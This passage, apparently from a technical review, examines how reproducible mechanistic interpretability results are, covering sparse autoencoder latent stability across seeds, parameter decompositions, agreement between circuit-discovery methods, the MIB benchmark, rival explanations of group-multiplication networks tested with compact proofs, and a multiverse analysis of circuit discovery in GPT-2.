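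An SAE can also reconstruct well with much less data than it needs for its latents to become consistent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents passed the strict test for sharing. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A looser test would have made the latents look more consistent. Even at 5 million tokens, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, though the two latents in a pair were often quite different. In another SAE, one such pair consisted of a latent for medical topics and a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

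Most of these figures may overstate how consistent SAEs are. The SAEs in the seed studies were trained on the same data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match, as Lim and colleagues point out. A shared seed can also make SAEs look more consistent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching Gemma latents between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

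### What happens to the latents that don't come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They estimated each latent's reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. This agreement looks much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the matching rule ignores encoder vectors and the dictionary is far smaller.

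The unstable latents affect the output less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected reconstruction, and GPT-2's predictions got only modestly worse when the resulting reconstruction was fed back into it. Removing the smaller number of stable latents did considerably more harm.

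Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Descriptions written by a language model included the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Typical unstable latents were active on words starting with "Tro" or "wr", while one stable latent was active on "no longer" and similar expressions.

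Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of the unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing rather than noise. By analogy, two people can describe positions on the same flat tabletop using different axes, one using north–south and east–west, the other using the two diagonals. If the network uses a low-dimensional region of its activation space in this way, each seed may produce different axes for that region.

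They tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the region they spanned was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

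In GPT-2, directions taken from one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs. But these directions occupy a large region, with an effective dimension of about 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace that large would capture roughly 60% of a typical vector, so some agreement is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports one mechanism but doesn't prove that it produces every unstable latent.

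If they are right, an analyst may be able to trust a region without trusting the individual latents inside it. More training wouldn't eliminate the unstable latents. Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, their share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Consistency as a training goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency as a main criterion for SAEs, partly for practical reasons. Explaining thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and researchers have to repeat it if the next run produces different ones. When the training data are private, outsiders can't check an explanation directly, so recurrence across runs is some of the best evidence they can get. People who steer a model or delete knowledge by editing latents also tend to assume that the latents are well defined.

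They propose measuring consistency by the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of decoder vectors. For dictionaries A and B with n latents each:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents on each token, reached an average of about 0.80. That is well above what the pessimistic results suggest, though it doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared.

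They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistent dictionaries. If no two different combinations of k latents produce the same activation, then any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples must agree except for the order and scaling of their latents. The theorem assumes a very large number of examples, equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800, and for a real SAE it is more than any dataset contains. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 true features and only 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs, which use a penalty on activations to keep them sparse.

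On real models, Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. The conflict likely arises because the synthetic TopK SAEs had the right dictionary size and k. Nobody knows the right values for a language model, if there are any.

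The table also suggests a tradeoff, since the most stable SAE explains the least. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found a different tradeoff when they added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m. Among latents that survived training, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. In the setting where they give the counts, 1,699 out of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a real gain but far smaller than the percentages suggest. Steering with the surviving latents also worked more often, in 13.0% of attempts instead of 6.3%, counting only latents with a valid description.

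Their starting point was under 2%. Even by the looser test of decoder similarity alone, fewer than 10% of their unpenalised latents had a match, while Lim and colleagues got 64% from the same layer of the same model. Consistency figures therefore depend on the training recipe as much as on the model.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as the original. Some of its latents drifted back towards unstable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

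A method can also impose the same artificial parts on every run, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a null model. The share of stable latents collapsed, so the stability they found depends on something GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions were a poorer guide, because latents from the random network could still score high for interpretability.

### Parameter components

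Seeds matter for decompositions of the weights too. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested this with a method called targeted parameter decomposition (tPD). Instead of decomposing a whole network, tPD looks for the components that process a chosen set of inputs. It splits each weight matrix W like this:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

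Each component reads from one direction, V, and writes to another, U. The remainder, Δ, holds everything else. Training on the chosen inputs favors reproducing the model's output with as few components as possible, even when an adversary removes Δ and the inactive components in the most damaging way it can find. Training also uses ordinary text, with Δ left on, to keep the components from taking arbitrary values in directions that the chosen inputs never use. Without this second stream of data, removing a component disrupted the model on unrelated text.

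Vigouroux and Sharkey tested consistency on a four-block language model with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They ran tPD with two seeds, paired the components, and compared their similarities with those obtained when the second decomposition was random and untrained. The V directions agreed closely, but the U directions agreed less well in the parts of the attention heads that determine which positions the heads attend to. For comparison, they cite average similarities of 0.48 for U and 0.51 for V between runs of VPD with different seeds. VPD decomposes the same model in full.

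In the other check, they decomposed the model for the numpy prompt, for the pandas prompt, and for both together. If the components are real, the joint decomposition should be roughly the union of the separate ones. Of its 77 components, 69 had a strong match: 18 only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 that both prompts seem to use. The other eight had no strong match. This test is more demanding than changing the seed because it also changes the prompts used for the decomposition.

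Both results are encouraging, but two three-word prompts are about the easiest possible target. The full decomposition uses at least 1,708 components on the same inputs, compared with 77 for tPD. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute part of the difference to merging, since tPD may merge two components that are always active together on the chosen inputs. The 77 components could therefore be repeatable even if they combine smaller mechanisms.

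Disagreement between seeds can also be harmless. When a mechanism needs two or more components, many different sets of components add up to the same mechanism, much as different pairs of axes describe the same tabletop. It then makes more sense to compare the sums than the individual components.

An experiment on a larger, 12-block model gives stronger evidence that the components do what they appear to do. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of components specific to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" and swapped their output directions. The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition had not been trained to produce this result.

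Repeatable components can still leave something out. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number by two separate routes, either of which was enough. Because tPD favours small sets of components, it left many of the redundant ones in Δ. They found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed the four-block model's handling of CSS, the language used to style web pages.

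## Do different methods, and different researchers, find the same parts?

Agreement between two methods can be better evidence than agreement between two runs of one method, because a second algorithm is less likely to produce the same artificial parts. This holds only if the two methods could realistically have found different parts.

### How much agreement is worth

Most methods for finding circuits have a lot in common. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, lists at least ten algorithms in the EAP family alone, and all ten need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Methods that share a computation graph can only select from the same nodes and edges. If they also use the same prompts and type of ablation, they miss the same kinds of components. For example, if a name should come next in both the clean and corrupted prompts, ACDC, EAP and mask training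 would probably all leave out a head that only signals "a name comes next". Their agreement would not be evidence that the model can do without that head.

Different methods can also share an error if they score components one at a time. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched GPT-2's regular name movers on the IOI task and found an effect of only 0.14, because the backup name movers compensated. Patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. When they repeated the test with some later components held at their original values, so that these couldn't compensate, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the regular name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A fast method that approximates ordinary patching well would reproduce the misleading order, and the two methods would agree only because one approximates the other.

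Even so, methods often disagree. On the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the circuits from EAP-IG and ACDC had an overlap of 0.60 in a model with 70 million parameters but only 0.28 in one with 1.4 billion. Some of the disagreement may come from unfaithful circuits rather than from different faithful ones, because the comparison used circuits with the same number of edges, and EAP-IG needed at least 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC to produce a faithful circuit.

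### Hand-found circuits as the answer key

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, they compared its circuits with ones that people had found by hand. Each component the method includes is a hit if it belongs to the hand-found circuit and a false alarm if it doesn't. Loosening the method's threshold produces more of both, and a good method finds most of the hits while there are still few false alarms. *IBCircuit* (2026) still uses this test. Its mask-training method beat the alternatives on IOI but did worse than ACDC on the greater-than task.

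The hand-found circuits used to score these methods may be wrong. Shi and colleagues found unnecessary edges in the hand-found IOI circuit, and a method that correctly leaves out such an edge can score lower for it. These circuits also aren't an independent check, since the people who found them relied on patching too.

A circuit can also closely match a hand-found circuit and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 51%. A single missing edge can cause much of the failure. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first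 MLP block, which was essential.

Hanna and colleagues did find overlap informative when they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The more nodes two circuits shared, the better they did on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86. The exceptions had intermediate overlap. For example, the circuit for naming the country of a given capital had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for completing phrases like "diamonds, and other" with the right category. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. A single overlap score can't predict both results. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness separately and publishing every edge's score, so that comparisons can give crucial edges more weight.

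Ranking circuits by faithfulness can also put the wrong one first. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, collected circuits from ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They ranked the circuits in each pair by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's, a common measure of faithfulness, and by how well they reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that ranked higher on faithfulness was worse at reproducing the answers.

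Some conflict is natural, because a tiny change in probability can flip a close answer. But Geng and colleagues suspect a deeper problem with ablating everything outside a circuit. The remaining parts receive unusual inputs, so a circuit may score well because it handles those inputs, whether or not it matches what the model normally does. When they restored some of the model's original signals, the wrong preference reversed in 96 of the 100 cases they had selected. This supports their diagnosis, but because the cases were selected, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

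### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods by how faithful their circuits are, rather than by how well they match circuits found by hand. It covers indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also includes some artificial models with planted circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and reports the results of a competition that used the benchmark.

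For a circuit C, faithfulness is:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. MIB summarises the curve of f against size in two ways. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be about 1.5, which looks excellent, but CMD would be 0.5, which is poor.

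Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. These are some of the IOI results on private test data as of November 2025:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| EAP, patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG, patching | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
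| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Bootstrapped selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the edge scores from three versions of EAP and a mask-training method. Bootstrapped selection resamples the prompts and drops edges with unstable scores that switch between positive and negative. The ensemble generally did best on CPR and bootstrapped selection on CMD.

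On GPT-2, EAP did far better with patching than with mean ablation. MIB always ablates by patching from corrupted prompts, so a method that searches with the same ablation has an advantage. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model does, so they describe the model poorly. They can't be the same circuits that gave the ensemble its CMD of 0.03, because a curve that averages 2.43 is too far from 1 to produce a CMD that low.

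Which method scores better still sometimes depends on the metric. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method, JuntaLearner, with the released circuits of a recent competitor, MAttr, on MIB's public test data. JuntaLearner had the better CMD and MAttr the better CPR, mostly because MAttr's circuits overshoot the full model's performance. They also object that both metrics give circuits containing 50% of the model as much weight as circuits containing 1%, although people want small circuits.

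MIB shows which methods score well, but not whether they find the same parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) traces circuits through the geometry of the vectors for answer tokens, which is a more independent approach than another version of EAP would be. Its scores are close to those of EAP and EAP-IG. That could mean that all three find the same mechanism, or that many different sets of edges can score well.

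### Two readings of the same small network

People can disagree about a network even when it is tiny and they know its task completely. The best-documented case concerns networks trained to multiply permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging items, and the product xy of two permutations is the result of doing y and then x. The permutations of three items form a group called S₃, which has six members. S₅, for five items, has 120. The network receives x and y as arbitrary labels and must output the label of xy. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero.

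Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks use representations. A representation gives every permutation a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For S₃, number the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3. Every rearrangement of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes it. The sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, called the trace, is 2 for leaving the triangle alone, −1 for each of the two rotations, and 0 for each of the three reflections. On this reading, the network works in three steps:

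1. It looks up the matrices of x and y.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of xy.
3. For each candidate answer z, it multiplies the result by the matrix of z's inverse and takes the trace. If z is right, the two matrices cancel and the trace is as large as possible.

The same recipe covers an earlier account of networks that do modular addition, in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

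Their main S₅ network fitted this account well. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. One was one-dimensional and recorded only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other was the "standard" representation, a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. The hidden layer divided neatly between them, with 119 neurons for the standard representation, seven for the other, and two always off. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the directions that held the standard matrix of xy, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

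Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this setup for S₅ and S₆ and argued instead that the networks use cosets. A coset is the set you get by multiplying every member of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the group, by the same permutation. For example, the two permutations in S₃ that leave item 3 in place form a subgroup, and its cosets divide S₃ into three pairs according to where item 3 ends up.

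A neuron can use cosets to test a simple fact about the product, for instance whether xy moves item 1 to place 3. Suppose y moves item 1 to place k, and x moves whatever is in place j to place 3. Then xy moves item 1 to place 3 exactly when j equals k. The network can give places 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2, and have the neuron subtract the value of k from the value of j. The difference is zero if the places match. If it is positive, the neuron activates and raises the logits of all answers that do *not* move item 1 to place 3. The ReLU outputs zero for negative differences, so other neurons have to detect those. Nine tests of this kind are enough to identify any member of S₃, and 25 are enough for S₅.

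Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. More than 99% of the neurons followed the cosets of some subgroup at least loosely, and the vast majority had almost exactly one value per coset. If the coset account is right, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network without further training, because a single neuron can then catch both positive and negative differences. The replacement cut the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

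Stander and colleagues argued that much of the evidence for representations fits cosets equally well. S₃ shows why. Take any x and y, and compare the trace for each candidate answer with the number of items that the candidate puts in the same place as xy does:

| Candidate answer | Trace | Items in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| xy itself | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the two others that differ from xy by a rotation | −1 | 0 |
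| Each of the three that differ from xy by a reflection | 0 | 1 |

The number in the last column is always one more than the trace. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching places would therefore rank the answers identically, so the ranking of their logits couldn't distinguish the two methods.

The two accounts do conflict about what happens inside the network. Chughtai and colleagues reported that they could recover the product's matrices from the hidden layer. Stander and colleagues found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional representation of even and odd. Both teams supported their accounts with ablations.

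### The structure both teams missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined, so the teams' different findings weren't due to having trained different networks. That explanation had been plausible because Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks trained from different seeds learn different representations.

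The triangle shows how both can be true. The six matrices of S₃ rotate or flip the triangle, and each sends every corner to a corner. The matrices therefore only permute the corner vectors, and Wu and colleagues call a set with this property a ρ-set, where ρ is the usual symbol for a representation. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors, which are the corners of the four-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

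They found that each neuron uses two vectors from a ρ-set, b and b′, and a direction a. Writing ρ(x) for the matrix of x, its weights are:

- from x: bᵀρ(x)a
- from y: −aᵀρ(y)b′
- to the logit of z: −bᵀρ(z)b′

Each weight is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The weights are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because the weight from x depends only on where the inverse of x sends the corner b, and the weight from y depends only on where y sends b′. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the earlier example are the scaled horizontal positions of the triangle's corners, with corner 1 on the right, corner 2 at the top and corner 3 on the left.

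Both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how they fit together. There is at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set, all the neurons in the circuit share the same direction a, and the output weights use the same vectors as the input weights. In an ideal network of this kind, the logit of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so if the network gets one pair of permutations right, it gets every pair right.

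The new account also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 study by Chughtai and colleagues, in which networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another representation with the same number of dimensions. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest ρ-sets for these representations have five and ten vectors, respectively, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

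### Explanations as proofs

A neat story that unifies two earlier stories could still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues put it to a test called compact proofs. Jason Gross, one of the coauthors, had introduced the method with another group earlier in 2024. The analyst writes a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. In this case the verifier worked as follows:

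1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair x and y, calculate a lead that the right answer is sure to have over every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which some of the lead must remain.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the real network can reduce that lead by at most 4, the right answer is certain to win. If the best available limit on the reduction is 12, the pair doesn't count towards the guarantee, though the network may well get it right.

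A program can find the accuracy of such a small network without an explanation by trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations in S₅. A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy needs no explanation either. An explanation is useful if it saves the verifier work without weakening the guarantee much. For example, if a neuron really has one value per coset, the verifier can check one member of each coset and skip the others. If the explanation is false, the idealised network will be far from the real one and the guarantee will be weaker. A vague explanation also weakens the guarantee, because the verifier has to assume the worst about anything left open.

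This is why a shorter proof and a tighter bound together indicate a better explanation. The record of the verifier's run can be turned directly into a formal proof, so a faster run means a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity. Ordinary faithfulness scores measure only something like accuracy, so an "explanation" that includes the whole network gets a perfect score.

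Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared the verifiers:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, only networks that fit the account | 91.7% | – |

They got no useful bound from the representation account either, which leaves open how the ReLU neurons do the multiplication.

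The average was 50.4%, but the ρ-set verifier guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks deviated from the account. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. The 91.7% figure covers only the 55 networks without these defects. It is slightly inflated, because the team identified the defects by looking at networks where the proof had failed. The failures were still informative, because every network showed both of the older patterns, and without the proofs the team could easily have believed that it understood them all.

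The 0% for cosets is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a useless bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A tight bound, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation.

For interventions, they suggest roughly the reverse. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true, and the results still went in the same direction as before. So an intervention can count heavily against an explanation if it doesn't go as predicted, but a result that matches the prediction may fit several explanations.

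### What the proofs cost and what they leave open

The main drawback is the labour involved, because each new explanation needs its own verifier, and someone has to understand the network well enough to write it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) lists earlier successes with networks that pick the largest of several numbers, do modular addition or multiply members of a group, and names writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to handling larger models. One suggested way round this is to base the proof on a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder with latents shared across several layers. This is still only a plan for scaling up, and a proof that settles a dispute about a circuit in a language model remains a long way off.

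Other researchers are looking for measures that don't require a proof about accuracy. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also judge explanations by faithfulness and complexity, but they measure complexity by the length of the description. They hope to automate the search for explanations that are both faithful and short.

Permutations are also unusually easy to prove things about, because there are finitely many inputs and each has one right answer. For the IOI task, an analyst would first have to decide which sentences count, and the guarantee would then have to hold for the worst case among them. Many disputes about circuits are partly about which sentences to count, which a proof can't settle.

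Compact proofs may not show which of two explanations is better, even when a proof can be written for each. If one explanation gives a shorter proof and the other a tighter bound, the analyst has to decide which matters more. If they do equally well on both, the method gives no reason to prefer either.

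## How much does the result depend on the analyst's settings?

Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the same data and often got different circuits, but those seven cover only a few of the possible combinations. Psychologists had the same problem with statistical analyses, and some responded by running every combination they could defend.

### Multiverse analysis

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, named this approach multiverse analysis. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs all the combinations, and reports how the conclusion varies. Their example was a published finding that single women are less religious when they are fertile, while women in relationships are more religious. The original researchers had surveyed 275 women and had to make several arbitrary choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether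 a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. Steegen et al. listed options for five such choices, many of them from the same researchers' other papers. This gave 180 combinations, of which 120 had no conflicting options. The published analysis had p = 0.012, but only seven of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Multiverse analysis can also show which choice matters most. In a second survey, the corresponding result for social attitudes was significant in 49% of 210 combinations of choices. It was nearly always significant if women who gave the ambiguous answer counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship. More analysis can't determine which is right. Steegen et al. suggest removing the choice by asking a clearer question in the next survey, which they call deflating the multiverse.

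Publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data (pre-registration) doesn't solve the problem, because a setting chosen in advance can be just as arbitrary.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method with a standard plot and a statistical test. They include a specification only if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid, and isn't redundant with another one. The upper half of the plot shows the estimate from each specification, and the lower half shows which choices produced it. They applied the method to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The 1,728 specifications gave estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant. To test the curve as a whole, the analyst shuffles the names among the hurricanes, reruns every specification,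 and repeats this many times. Any link between names and deaths in the shuffled data is due to chance, so these data serve as a null model.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Each analysis in these examples produces a number, so the results are easy to compare. Circuits are harder to compare because two of them can differ in a few edges and still support the same conclusions. In August 2026, Mahale published a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery that addresses this by using a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short, structured statement about the model, covering which band of layers the circuit relies on and how large the circuit is.

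Mahale's motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation describing how a system reaches its decisions. Circuits are an obvious source of evidence for this documentation. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts, given the same system and tool, would file the same description.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task and pre-registered the plan in a public code repository. The study varied seven choices, including the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the metric and the seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 led to a statement, and a rule fixed in advance discarded the other 52.3%.

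Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of all pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. Suppose ten specifications use two metrics and give these results:

| Statement | Metric A | Metric B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers do the work | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Late layers do the work | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle layers do the work | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ten specifications make 45 pairs. Of these, 10 pairs agree on early layers, three on late layers and one on middle layers. The other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. If everyone had to use the same metric, only the 20 pairs that share a metric would matter. Twelve of those disagree (four under metric A and eight under metric B), so the flip rate would be 60%.

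In the real grid, the flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The rate would be 50% with two equally common statements and 75% with four. The most common statement, that early layers are responsible, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, that late layers are responsible, came from 28.5%.

These two statements could both be partly true, though they would look contradictory in a filing. The model has to detect the repeated name before it can copy the other one, and a small circuit might include only one of these steps.

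The metric influenced the result more than any other single choice in the grid. Standardising it still left a flip rate of 59.4%, so agreeing on a metric would solve only a small part of the problem.

The median overlap between the circuits was only 4%, partly because they ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges.

### The effect of circuit size

Circuit size also distorts the flip rate. Only about a fifth of the pairs compare circuits of the same size, and the statement mentions size, so two circuits can disagree only because one is larger. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is still above the threshold Mahale had set in advance, but controlling for size reduced disagreement far more than standardising the metric did.

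Mahale also gives the flip rate for each size separately, alongside the rate for random circuits:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
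| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

No circuits disagree at the two largest sizes, which lowers the average. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, about 45% of same-size pairs disagree. This figure is probably more relevant, because people look for circuits to get a small explanation.

Up to 200 edges, discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, which is good evidence that the result depends on the network and not only on the analyst's settings. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits are more stable, but this is because a large random sample of edges contains much the same mix of layers every time, so it nearly always leads to the same statement. When sizes are weighted by their number of pairs, the flip rate is about 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

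A conclusion can also hold when the circuit's size changes a lot. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of their study of rare and common words with the next higher and next lower ACDC thresholds. The circuits grew or shrank by a factor of two to three, but the study's main measure, how far edges found with one group of words also help with the others, moved by at most 5.5 percentage points. That conclusion was about what the edges do. Statements about where the edges are and how many there are, like Mahale's, may be especially sensitive to settings.

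### Do the circuits succeed on the same prompts?

Two circuits with different edges might still behave alike. To check, Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit got right and compared the circuits in pairs. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts.

That figure needs a correction for chance. If two circuits are each right on 60% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so they will agree on 52% without having anything in common. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

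κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. If the two circuits in this example agreed on 76% of prompts, kappa would be (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

In Mahale's study, kappa was only 0.015, so knowing that one circuit succeeds on a prompt is almost no help in predicting whether another will. Kappa was also low at every size, between 0.016 and 0.047. Raw agreement rose from 52% to 92% only because the circuits' accuracy rose from 51% to 95%.

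Mahale takes this as evidence against the idea that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The low accuracy at the bottom of the range weakens the argument. If a circuit is counted as correct whenever it scores the right name above the wrong one, 51% is barely above chance, and there is no reason to expect circuits near chance to succeed on the same prompts. A third of the surviving specifications gave circuits of ten edges, so a large part of the sample could have this problem.

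Mahale also predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour, by at least ten percentage points. This held when all sizes were pooled, where 73.2% of pairs disagreed in their statements and the average disagreement on prompts was 39.7%. But the gap was below ten points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of them the behaviour differed more than the statements. Mahale reports both results and warns that the pooled one is misleading by itself.

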